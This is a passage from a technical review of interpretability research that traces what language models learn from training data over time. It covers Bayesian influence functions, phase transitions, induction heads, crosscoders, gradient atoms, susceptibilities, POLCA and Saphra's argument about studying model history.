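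The one-weight model fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how this relates to the classical formula. With $\varphi$ constant, the distribution of the weight $w$ is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance $\tfrac14$. Moving $w$ from 4 to $4+\delta$ raises the activation $2w$ by $2\delta$ and changes the loss on the 10 by $-6\delta + \tfrac12\delta^2$. The squared term has no covariance with $\delta$, so the covariance between the activation and the loss is $-12 \times \tfrac14 = -3$, and the influence is 3. Removing the 10 lowers its importance from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the activation is $-3$, the same as the classical estimate.

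To study a particular checkpoint $\theta^*$, Kreer and colleagues replace $\varphi$ with a term that keeps the weights close to it:

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k \ell(z_k,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

They draw samples from this distribution by starting at the checkpoint and taking many small, noisy training steps:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl(\nabla L(\theta) + \gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\Bigr) + \text{noise}$$

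Here $L$ is the total training loss, in practice estimated from a batch, and the noise has variance $\epsilon$. At each step, the program records the loss on every example of interest and the value of the query. The covariance between an example's losses and the query's values gives that example's influence.

This calculation doesn't invert a Hessian. In the model that multiplies its input by $a+b$, where the classical formula failed, the sampler can raise $a$ and lower $b$ by the same amount without changing any loss or output, so the covariance stays close to $-3$ if $\gamma$ is small. The definition also doesn't require a minimum, so it applies at any checkpoint. But at a checkpoint where the loss is still falling, the samples tend to drift toward lower loss, and $\gamma$ determines how far.

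Kreer and colleagues show that, near a minimum, the leading term of their formula is the classical influence function with damping $\gamma$. They concede that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose $\gamma$, even though it partly defines what the method measures.

### Accuracy and cost

In retraining tests with an image classifier on CIFAR-10, Bayesian influence predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC and better than TRAK, but EK-FAC was around five times faster. On a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million weights, Bayesian influence did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Poor sampling can bias the covariance, and taking more samples doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

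The method doesn't require preparing an inverse Hessian, so it suits small comparisons. Kreer and colleagues timed it on 400 training texts and 18 queries, and for the largest Pythia models it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. But every sample requires running the model on all the examples being compared, so searching a whole pretraining corpus would take a great deal of computation. Following a few hundred texts through many checkpoints is more practical.

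It also scores single tokens without extra work, because the program already computes a loss for each one. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" were strongly correlated, as were those on "3" and "three".

### What should happen during a transition

Lee and colleagues base their predictions on singular learning theory, which deals with models in which many different weights compute the same function. The theory divides the space of weights into regions called phases. How probable a phase is depends on its lowest loss $L$, the number of examples $n$ and a measure of complexity $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient. Ignoring smaller terms, the most probable phase is the one with the lowest

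$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose phase V has a loss per example 0.01 lower than phase U, but a complexity higher by 2. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss adds $10$ to the log odds of V over U and the higher complexity subtracts $2\log 1000 \approx 13.8$, so U is about 45 times as probable as V. With 2,000 examples, the figures are $20$ and $15.2$, and V is about 120 times as probable as U. Between those two sample sizes, the distribution moves from the simple solution to the complex one.

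During this change, some of the sampled weights belong to U and some to V. Let $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ be the probabilities of the two phases. The covariance between two losses then has two parts, because the losses vary together inside each phase and their averages also differ between phases. The first part is the average of the covariances inside the phases:

$$\pi_U\,\mathrm{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j) + \pi_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

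To find the second part, write $\mu_{i,U}$ for the average loss on example $i$ in phase U. The overall average is $\pi_U\mu_{i,U} + \pi_V\mu_{i,V}$, so U's average differs from it by $\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})$ and V's by $-\pi_U(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})$. Multiplying these deviations by the corresponding ones for example $j$, and weighting by the probabilities, gives

$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

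Suppose the transition lowers the average loss on one example by 1 and on another by 2. When the phases are equally likely, this between-phase covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.5$. When one phase is nine times as likely as the other, it is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.18$. It is zero when one phase has all the probability.

As a result, the influence can change sign. In the table, the covariance within each phase is $-0.3$, so outside the transition, training more on one example raises the loss on the other.

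| Probability of the new phase | Between-phase covariance | Total covariance | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Halfway through the transition, training more on the first example would lower the loss on the second, because both have lower loss in the new phase. The between-phase covariance is largest for the examples whose losses change most during the transition. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using peaks in influence to find transitions and the examples that characterise each one.

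### A network that learns animals before dogs

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a small network from *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019). The network has eight inputs, one for each object, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow or a pine. It must produce a list of 15 features for each object. The objects form a hierarchy: animals and plants, then mammals and birds within the animals, then single species.

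The network has two layers and no nonlinearity, which makes its training simple enough to describe with equations. The data splits into separate patterns, and each pattern has a strength $s$ that measures how much of the data it explains. The part of the pattern that the network has learned by time $t$ is

$$g(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/g_0}$$

where $g_0$ is its small starting value and $\tau$ sets the time scale. With $\tau = 1$ and $g_0 = 0.001$, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 2 at time 1.9, and half of a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.5. It learns the difference between animals and plants first because this is the strongest pattern.

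The dog's influence on the other objects followed the same order. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, giving the dog more weight improved performance on the sparrow. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the extra weight hurt performance on the sparrow. This harm peaked when the hidden representations of mammals and birds began to move apart. The harm to the cat peaked later, when the representations of dogs and cats separated.

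Irie and colleagues' formula for a layer's updates may explain this. An update on the dog also changes the network's output for the sparrow, in proportion to how similar the two animals' representations are. Early in training, the errors on the dog mostly concern what all animals have in common, so correcting them also improves the output for the sparrow. Later, the remaining errors concern mammals, but the two representations are still similar, so the update also pushes the sparrow's output toward a mammal's. Once the representations have separated, updates on the dog have little effect on the sparrow's output.

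To check the curves, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses on the other objects throughout training. The differences in loss rose and fell much as the Bayesian influence did. This agreement somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they chose the sampler settings for the main comparison by how well the results matched the retraining. An influence curve derived from the equations of the network's training, without the sampler, has a similar shape.

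In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different moments in a run of 10,000 passes. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. For the sparrow, the critical moment came earlier. Only the timing of the removal changed, so this is direct evidence that timing matters. But they added up the differences in loss only during each removal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

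### From Bayesian theory to gradient descent

These results are stronger evidence that influence changes during training than that the Bayesian explanation is correct. The retraining and the short removals used ordinary gradient descent, and the formula for $g(t)$ comes from the training dynamics, so the sign changes would still hold even if the theory of phases didn't apply to neural networks.

Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap in their work is the link between Bayesian learning and the behaviour of gradient descent. In the Bayesian theory, the distribution depends on which examples are in the data and how many there are, but not on their order or on the starting weights. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and it can stay near a worse solution for a long time because the route to a better one is nearly flat. A Bayesian transition happens when the data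 favours a new phase, but a transition in training can happen long after that.

The between-phase term appears only if the sampler's samples reach both phases. In the small network, the sampler settings whose results best matched retraining pulled the samples strongly back towards the checkpoint, so the samples may never have left its phase. If they didn't, the peaks came from changes in the loss close to the checkpoint, and the two-phase calculation is only an analogy for them.

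A model at an early checkpoint hasn't read most of its training data, yet the method assigns influence to texts the model will read only later. Lee and colleagues interpret such a score as the model's sensitivity to introducing the text. A curve of influence over training therefore shows how strongly the model would respond to an example at each point. To find out what the example did, a researcher also needs to know when the model read it.

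### Influence among tokens

For language models, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens by their role in the text: parts and ends of words, formatting, opening and closing brackets, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it also followed the same token earlier in the text. They then averaged the influence between all tokens of two classes at many checkpoints of Pythia models.

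Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and interfered with each other later, as the models learned to tell them apart. Influence among tokens in induction patterns began to strengthen near step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Lee and colleagues compare this timing with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), in which the induction circuit of Pythia models also peaked at about 30,000 steps.

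Step 128 is very early for an induction head. In the smallest Pythia model, Chen and colleagues saw the head's score rise steeply only between steps 1,200 and 2,000. The early rise could come from learning common pairs. Under the definition of the class, a pair such as "of the" counts as an induction pattern whenever it occurs twice in a text, but a model can learn to predict "the" after "of" without looking back at the earlier occurrence.

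A second experiment avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight Pythia model themselves and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first, so the model could predict the second half only by copying. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly and then levelled off, while influence involving the first halves hardly changed. The induction heads' scores began to rise just before the influence did, so measuring influence could detect the transition here but not predict it.

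### Extra weight at different moments

To test whether timing matters for induction heads, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps. They then repeated the run, each time making tokens in induction patterns count four times as much as usual for 500 steps. The starting weights and the order of the data stayed the same.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on the induction head |
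|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed later or not stably |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formed about as usual, but stayed strong for longer |
| 3,000–3,500, 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, most clearly in the last two runs |

The head formed at about step 7,000 without extra weight, and as early as step 5,000 when the extra weight was applied at the right time. Extra weight worked best at the stage of training when, in the unaltered run, the influence among induction tokens was quickly becoming more negative, meaning that progress on one repetition increasingly went together with progress on others.

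The harm from early weighting is surprising and hard to reconcile with Wang and Murfet's result. They used the same fourfold weighting throughout training, in models of the same size, and their heads formed sooner. Either the later benefit outweighed the early harm, or the harm came from the sudden return to normal weights after 500 steps. Lee and colleagues also didn't test extra weight on an equal number of random tokens, so the early delay might come from disturbing the first steps of training in general rather than from weighting induction tokens.

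### Which texts, and when the model reads them

In Chen and colleagues' replacement test, influential texts worked whichever part of training they came from, which seems to contradict the importance of timing. But the model read all of them at the same steps, whereas Lee and colleagues gave extra weight to the same kind of tokens at different steps. A simple model of an induction head's formation has room for both results. Let $d(t)$ be the amount of useful data at step $t$ and $r(t)$ the model's receptiveness at that step, and suppose that the head forms when

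$$\sum_{t} r(t)\,d(t) \ge C$$

for some threshold $C$. The even spread of influential texts that Chen and colleagues found means that $d(t)$ is roughly constant. Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that $r(t)$ is not, and that it may even be negative at first.

Chen and colleagues go further in their account of steady accumulation and treat $r(t)$ as constant too. Their scores are weak evidence for this because their algorithm, as written, scores every text with one set of weights. If they applied it that way, a text's score could not depend on the step at which the model read it.

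Their data gives a reason to expect $r(t)$ to change. An induction head depends on a previous-token head. In the smallest Pythia model, the previous-token head formed earlier, within steps 0 to 1,199, while the induction head formed within steps 1,000 to 1,999. Until the previous-token head works, repetitive text may contribute little to forming the induction head.

They also compared two ways of adding natural influential texts to this model's training. Spreading the texts over steps 900 to 1,400 always worked better than inserting them all at step 900. This fits the idea that the model was more receptive at the later steps, but Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, that a sudden block of unusual text disrupts training.

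To decide between the two readings, a researcher could insert the same set of repetitive texts at different steps in separate runs and record when the head forms. Suppose that each step supplies 1 unit of useful data, the threshold is 500 and the inserted texts add 100 units. If $r(t)$ is always 1, inserting the texts at any point before step 400 makes the head form at step 400 instead of 500. If $r(t)$ is 0 until step 300 and 1 afterwards, the head normally forms at step 800. Inserting the texts before step 300 then changes nothing, while inserting them after it makes the head form at step 700. The researcher could also insert random texts at the same steps to measure the effect of the interruption itself, and repeat the runs with several random seeds to check whether the difference is reliable.

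### Following features between checkpoints

Lee and colleagues always measured influence on a loss, so their scores are only indirect evidence about representations. The Bayesian influence function works for any number computed from the weights, including a feature's activation, but the researcher has to find the feature first and then recognise it at other checkpoints. Recognising it is hard when each checkpoint has its own sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoders' features need not correspond.

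A crosscoder solves the problem by describing several checkpoints with one list. For a given input, it reconstructs the activations $h^{(c)}$ of every checkpoint $c$ from the same feature strengths $z_i$, with a separate direction for each checkpoint:

$$h^{(c)} \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{(c)}$$

A feature can keep its identity while its direction drifts between checkpoints. If its direction vector is close to zero at one checkpoint, the feature is absent there.

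*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this to pairs and triplets of language model checkpoints, including Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more of the crosscoder's features never became active.

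The researchers ranked the features by how much they contributed to the model's performance on grammatical tasks. Between 1 and 286 billion tokens of training, features for particular tokens faded, as did features that nobody could interpret. More abstract ones took their place, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs, like "arrival". The features kept changing after the model's accuracy stopped improving, so a constant score on a task can hide changes in how the model performs it. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also studies how features develop.

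Crosscoders can narrow the search for the data behind a feature by showing which checkpoints it appeared between, and they don't require anyone to name the feature in advance. That interval can still be very long. For example, a Pythia model goes through more than 130,000 updates between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

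## Finding what the data taught without naming it first

A crosscoder can find a feature that nobody has named, but a researcher must then use that feature as a query to find the data behind it. Other methods need no query. Researchers measure how a model responds to many pieces of data, put the measurements in a large table and use a program to find patterns in it. They then read the examples in each pattern to work out what the model learned from the data.

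### One gradient per document

To audit a model with ordinary attribution, a researcher has to think of each behaviour and then score every document for it. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) instead searches for directions of weight change that many documents share.

Rosser tested the method on Gemma-3 4B, after fine-tuning it on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses covering arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code and other tasks. Rosser used LoRA, so fine-tuning changed only 2.2 million weights. The method first computes the gradient of the loss on each pair in the fine-tuned model, which gives 5,000 lists of 2.2 million numbers.

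The next step shortens and rescales these lists, because a few directions in which the loss curves steeply would otherwise dominate any comparison. For each of the 136 small matrices that LoRA trains, EK-FAC supplies the main directions $Q$ and the curvature $\lambda$ along each of them. Rosser keeps the top 50 directions and divides by the square root of the curvature:

$$\hat g = \frac{Q^\top g}{\sqrt{\lambda + \epsilon}}$$

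Suppose two documents have the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and the curvature is 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The cosine between the gradients is 0.98 because both have a large first component. Dividing each component by the square root of the curvature in its direction gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which have a cosine of zero.

Each document now has a list of 6,800 numbers, which Rosser scales to length one. Sparse dictionary learning then writes every list as a weighted sum of a few shared directions, called atoms:

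$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

Most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero. This is the same kind of decomposition a sparse autoencoder performs, but on gradients instead of activations.

Rosser judges each atom by its coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of original gradients from the 20 documents on which the atom is most active. Reversing the projection turns an atom into a change $v_j$ to the model's weights, which a researcher can add or subtract to see the effect. The whole procedure took about 25 minutes.

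The gradients come from the finished model, so they show how each document would change it now, not how the document changed it during training. Scaling the gradients to the same length also gives documents the model already handles well as much weight as those it still gets wrong.

### What the atoms contained

Of the 500 atoms, 5 had a coherence above 0.5 and 43 had a coherence above 0.1. The top five were about factual questions with short answers (0.725), grammar editing, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Rosser described the top 50 by reading the 20 documents for each.

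The atoms corresponded to types of task much more than to subjects. Arithmetic had its own atom, while history and culture did not. Several tasks had more than one atom in the top 50, including grammar correction with three and code with five.

Rosser connects this with earlier evidence that models learn procedures from their training data. Another, simpler reason is that the dataset is a collection of tasks, and documents for the same task tend to have similar answers. Rosser concedes that more natural data might produce different atoms.

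Rosser considers most of the other atoms to be noise or overly broad mixtures. But the paper doesn't report the coherence of random sets of 20 documents, so it is hard to say how low an atom's coherence must be to count as noise.

### Steering with an atom

Rosser tested five atoms by adding each one to the model's weights or subtracting it, at five strengths. For each atom, Rosser used 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and detected the behaviour with a simple text pattern, such as two or more lines that begin with a bullet. The table gives the highest and lowest rates of the behaviour across settings.

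| Behaviour | Coherence | Normal rate | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing a block of code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Refusing until the user supplies missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Writing a bulleted list | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Writing a numbered list | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Three of the five atoms suppress their behaviour to near zero, and the atom for numbered lists roughly does, but code generation only falls to 28%. This contradicts Rosser's statement that all five suppress their behaviour to near zero.

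The reductions are weaker evidence than the increases, because a damaged model would also stop writing lists. Steering with the yes-or-no atom at high strengths made the model's answers incoherent. The refusal result is more convincing, because the steered model replied "Okay." where it had previously asked for the missing input. The best evidence that an atom found without labels can control a recognisable behaviour is the rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, which damage cannot explain. The rises of one and five percentage points are too small to mean much with 100 questions. Rosser also did not steer with random directions for comparison.

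The atom for bulleted lists had the largest effect, even though its coherence was barely above 0.1. Coherence is therefore a poor guide to an atom's effect, and some of the 457 atoms with coherence below 0.1, none of which Rosser tested, might work too.

Steering also doesn't show whether the documents in an atom produced the behaviour. Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, so the model could presumably write bulleted lists before Rosser's fine-tuning. To find out what the 143 documents active for that atom contributed, a researcher would have to fine-tune the model again without them.

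### A clustering test with a known answer

A grouping is easier to judge when the right groups are known. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) mixed solutions to mathematics problems from two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed the gradient of each solution in a third, smaller model, shortened the gradients with a random projection and clustered them. The clusters matched the two sources with an F1 score of 98.7%, where 100% is a perfect match.

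The gradients clearly reflected a real difference that nobody had labeled for the program. But the two models solve problems in different styles, so comparing the texts directly might have worked as well. Wu and colleagues wanted the clusters for training, not interpretation. They trained a model to produce each kind of solution on demand, so that repeated attempts at a problem would be more varied.

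### How a component responds to a shift in the data

An atom combines a document's effects on all the trained weights. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure the response of each component separately. They borrow the term "susceptibility" from physics, where it can describe how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a magnetic field. In a neural network, the outside influence is a slight shift in the data:

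$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

Here $q$ is the ordinary training data, $q'$ is some other data, such as program code, and $h$ is the small share that comes from $q'$. The component $C$ might be an attention head. Baker and colleagues hold all the other weights fixed and let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the overall loss $L$ when the weights of $C$ move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as $h$ grows. The average is over the same kind of distribution of nearby weights that Bayesian influence functions use, so the result is again a covariance:

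$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\; L' - L)$$

where $L'$ is the loss on the other data. If the loss on a test example takes the place of $\phi_C$, and a single training example replaces the shift in the data, the formula gives the Bayesian influence function. To get a value for a single token, Baker and colleagues replace $L'$ with the loss $\ell$ on that token in its context.

Suppose half of all tokens are type A and half are type B. Three equally likely settings of a head's weights raise the loss on A by 0, 2 and 4 and don't affect the loss on B, so the overall loss rises by 0, 1 and 2. The difference $\ell - L$ is 0, 1 and 2 for A and 0, −1 and −2 for B, so the susceptibilities are −0.67 for A and 0.67 for B.

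Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as "expression", meaning that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as "suppression", meaning that the head hinders that prediction. The example gives a reason to be careful with the second label, since type B has a positive susceptibility even though the head has no effect on it. This happens because the measure compares each token with the average.

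They applied the method to a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. Their table had a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the rows varied most.

The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads responded alike along it, and it separated the starts of words from their ends. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects how the model divides text into words. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it set the heads involved in induction apart from all the others in four separately trained models. A third component had some connection with closing brackets.

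The analysis didn't use which heads were induction heads, but the researchers already knew this from earlier work. Without that knowledge, they could easily have dismissed a component that explained 0.4% of the variation as noise. The component also appeared in all four models, which is a better reason to take it seriously because it doesn't depend on knowing what the component means.

### Maps of training and an unexpected structure

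Researchers had already mapped how a network's representations change during training. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) designed the "time-travelling visualisation" in *DeepVisualInsight* for open-ended exploration. After each pass through the training data, a small second network turned an image classifier's representations, each with 512 numbers, into points on a plane. The second network kept similar representations close together and made each map resemble the previous one, so a user could follow a photograph's point from map to map.

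Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong label. The correctly labelled images soon moved into the region for their class. Many of the mislabelled ones stayed in the region for their true class, and some moved to the wrong class only late in training. The map shows this delay, but the user has to work out the cause.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped the small language model using its susceptibilities. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head. The program UMAP places tokens with similar susceptibilities near each other on a plane. The researchers coloured the points by token type, using eight types such as word endings, digits and induction patterns.

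After 900 training steps, the colours were mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads were forming, the induction patterns separated from the rest and the long, thin cloud of points thickened. The map therefore showed a development researchers already knew about.

It also showed a structure that Wang and colleagues had not already identified, which they call the "spacing fin". By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and line breaks) had separated from the main cloud, and it later rejoined the cloud as a protrusion. These tokens follow other spacing tokens, and those further out generally follow longer runs of them, in some cases hundreds. The researchers conclude that the model has learned to tell spacing tokens apart and count them, perhaps with many heads working together, but they don't yet know how it does this.

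The fin is the clearest discovery among these results, because nobody had asked whether the model counts spaces. It was easier to find because spacing tokens already had their own colour, and because the model's vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens leaves many spaces as separate tokens, which makes them unusually common. UMAP can distort distances, but the fin stayed separate when the researchers changed one of the main UMAP settings. The overall map looked much the same in three other training runs.

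### Working backwards to the data

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in the opposite direction, to choose data that will produce a desired structure. Let $d\mu$ be a small change in the averages of $\phi_C$ for all the components and $dh$ a small change in how much each piece of data counts. Then

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad dh = \chi^{+} d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The matrix $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the table of susceptibilities. It gives the smallest change in the data that would have the desired effect, if one exists.

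The table can be split into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern among the components. Each link has a strength. If the strength is 2, a change of 0.5 in the data pattern produces one unit of change in the component pattern. If the strength is 0.1, the formula gives a required change of 10, but it holds only for small changes, so a change that large would probably not produce the intended result. Reweighting the data cannot produce a structure that none of the data patterns affects.

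When the target was the pattern linked to induction heads, this calculation led to the reweighting of repeated tokens that sped up or prevented the heads' formation. Wang and Murfet also changed the training data to stunt the spacing fin, and to grow a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters. These experiments tie the fin to the training data more firmly than the map alone does. But they test the effect on susceptibilities, so they don't confirm that the model counts spaces.

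In their other main experiment, models learn to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. One requires the brackets to be properly nested, and the other requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules classify a sequence like ")(" differently, because it has equal numbers but isn't nested. Both rules have the same loss, so the one with the lower learning coefficient should be more probable. Wang and Murfet therefore calculated which training sequences would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. These were sequences that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers. Retraining on modified data changed the proportion of models that learned each rule.

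For this experiment, the researchers had to identify both rules and decide which one they wanted. Susceptibilities can be measured without a query, but using them to choose data requires one.

### Examples that improve together

Sudden drops in the loss often mark the moment when a model acquires a skill, but most of the loss curve is smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that the curve hides many sudden changes, because it averages over all the examples and all the directions in which the weights move.

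Their method, POLCA, separates both. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ in the space of weights, the contribution of one training interval is approximately

$$\bigl(b \cdot \nabla \ell(x, \theta_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\bigr)$$

The first factor is how quickly the loss on $x$ changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. The full version adds a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the loss on an example falls by 3 per unit along one and rises by 3 per unit along the other. The contributions are −0.3 and 0.3, which cancel, so the loss stays the same even though the model has changed.

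Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curved most steeply at a series of checkpoints. They kept a running total of each example's contributions over training and, for each direction separately, grouped examples whose totals followed similar curves.

They first trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, which requires a skill they could check for, carrying a one to the next digit. In sums of random numbers, about half of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry. The table shows the highest share of carries in any cluster, and how many clusters had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

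| How they split the loss | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By example only | 51.4% | 0% |
| By example and single weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| By example and random direction | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| By example and high-curvature direction | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Clustering the ordinary loss curves did no better than chance at finding carries, while splitting them by direction found a cluster of at least 150 digits in which 97% involve a carry. POLCA had more chances to succeed because it could search up to 50 directions, but luck would not produce a cluster that large with so few exceptions. Random directions also worked quite well, which suggests that finding the carrying skill doesn't depend on a particular choice of directions.

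The number of late breakthroughs does depend on that choice, falling by more than 90% with random directions. The figure of "a third of the clusters" therefore reflects this way of splitting the loss as much as the model itself.

The result is also limited as an example of discovery in two other ways. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings and the type of direction by how well they performed on the addition task, and they needed the labels for carrying to pick out the best cluster. Without those labels, someone who had never heard of carrying would have had to recognise it by reading the sums.

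They then applied the method, with similar settings, to a model with 40 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss moved one way for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the opposite way for similar noun phrases that are items in a list. The researchers don't report how often random groups of words would receive an equally simple description.

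The examples in both experiments came from validation data, which the model didn't train on. A cluster therefore shows which examples benefited from the same change in the weights. Finding the training documents that caused the change would take another step, such as comparing their gradients with the direction.

### What the researcher still chooses

All these programs run without a named concept, so in that sense they do need no question in advance. A person or a labelling program supplies the concepts afterwards, and the earlier objection about hidden hypotheses applies to that step. Rosser's descriptions of atoms are based on reading 20 documents for each atom. Kangaslahti and colleagues label clusters by part of speech, so a cluster of words that share a meaning but not a part of speech could go unlabelled.

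The decomposition method also affects what people find. Suppose one group of documents has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and another group of the same size has $(0.6, 0.8)$. A sparse dictionary can return one direction for each group. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average and then returns only the direction in which the groups differ, $(0.4, -0.8)$. Both describe the data perfectly, but the dictionary's directions look like two separate skills, while the principal component looks like a single contrast. This may be why the starts and ends of words appear as opposite ends of one component in Baker and colleagues' analysis, while Rosser's atoms look like a list of tasks.

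The results also depend on a method's settings. When Rosser lowered the penalty that keeps the coefficients sparse from 0.1 to 0.01, a typical atom was active on about 2,500 documents instead of 100 and mixed unrelated patterns. At a penalty of 1, no atom was active on any document. The three atoms for grammar correction might reflect three things the model learned, or they might result from the choice of 500 atoms. Running the decomposition with 100 and 1,000 atoms, and on gradients from a second fine-tuning run, would help show which.

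Reading the results is also the slow part. Someone who checks 20 documents for each of 500 atoms reads up to 10,000 texts, twice the size of the dataset, and most of the atoms may mean nothing. Ranking the atoms by coherence reduces the work but would have put the most effective one in 41st place.

### Weights, loss and representations

Of these methods, only DeepVisualInsight works directly on representations. Gradient Atoms and the clusters from Wu and colleagues describe changes to the weights. POLCA divides up changes in the loss, and susceptibilities measure how the loss responds when a component's weights vary. Wang and colleagues distinguish their susceptibility maps from earlier maps of activations. Two tokens can be neighbours on a susceptibility map because the same heads matter for predicting them, even if the model's activations for the two are quite different.

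Changing a model's weights affects its representations. If applying an atom changes a layer's weight matrix by $D$, the pre-activation for an input $x$ changes by $Dx$, as in Pfahler and Morik's sum. $Dx$ usually varies with the input, so an atom doesn't correspond to one fixed direction in a layer.

A researcher could still look for a connection by running Gemma on many prompts, with and without the atom for bulleted lists, and comparing the activations. If the differences mostly lay along one SAE feature, the documents in the atom would be good candidates for the data that shaped it. To test this, the researcher could fine-tune the model again without those documents and compare it with a model fine-tuned without an equal number of random ones.

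## Whether a representation can be understood without its history

Researchers need stored updates, extra checkpoints or new training runs to trace a representation back to its training. Most interpretability researchers study only the finished model. Why the model has a representation is openly a question about the past. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that people who ignore the past can also be wrong about what a structure does now, even though studying only the finished model seems reasonable for learning what a representation encodes or what the model uses it for.

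### Saphra's argument

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Saphra criticises methods that "only look at the final state of the model". She argues that training can leave behind structures that have no function in the final model. Early in training, a language model behaves much like an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. Later, it shows more linguistic patterns. A structure that served the early strategy may survive after the model stops relying on it, like the human tailbone. Other structures may never have had a function, and Saphra compares these side effects of training to junk DNA.

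Her second premise is that the finished model doesn't show which structures are leftovers. A neuron that responds to pictures of cats responds in the same way whether or not later layers use its output. Researchers can test whether the neuron matters by switching it off, but Saphra gives two reasons for caution. Such tests often change only a few units slightly, so they can miss interactions between units. They also give the later layers activations unlike those in training, so the model may behave erratically even if the neuron played no part in its normal strategy.

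If both premises are true, an explanation that assumes every structure has a present function can be wrong. Saphra calls such explanations just-so stories, after tales like "How the Leopard Got His Spots".

Saphra doesn't estimate how many structures are leftovers or claim that every explanation needs a history. She accepts that studying a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property, or that a layer still contains some kind of information. She also says that watching training can't replace experiments for testing causal claims. She proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints.

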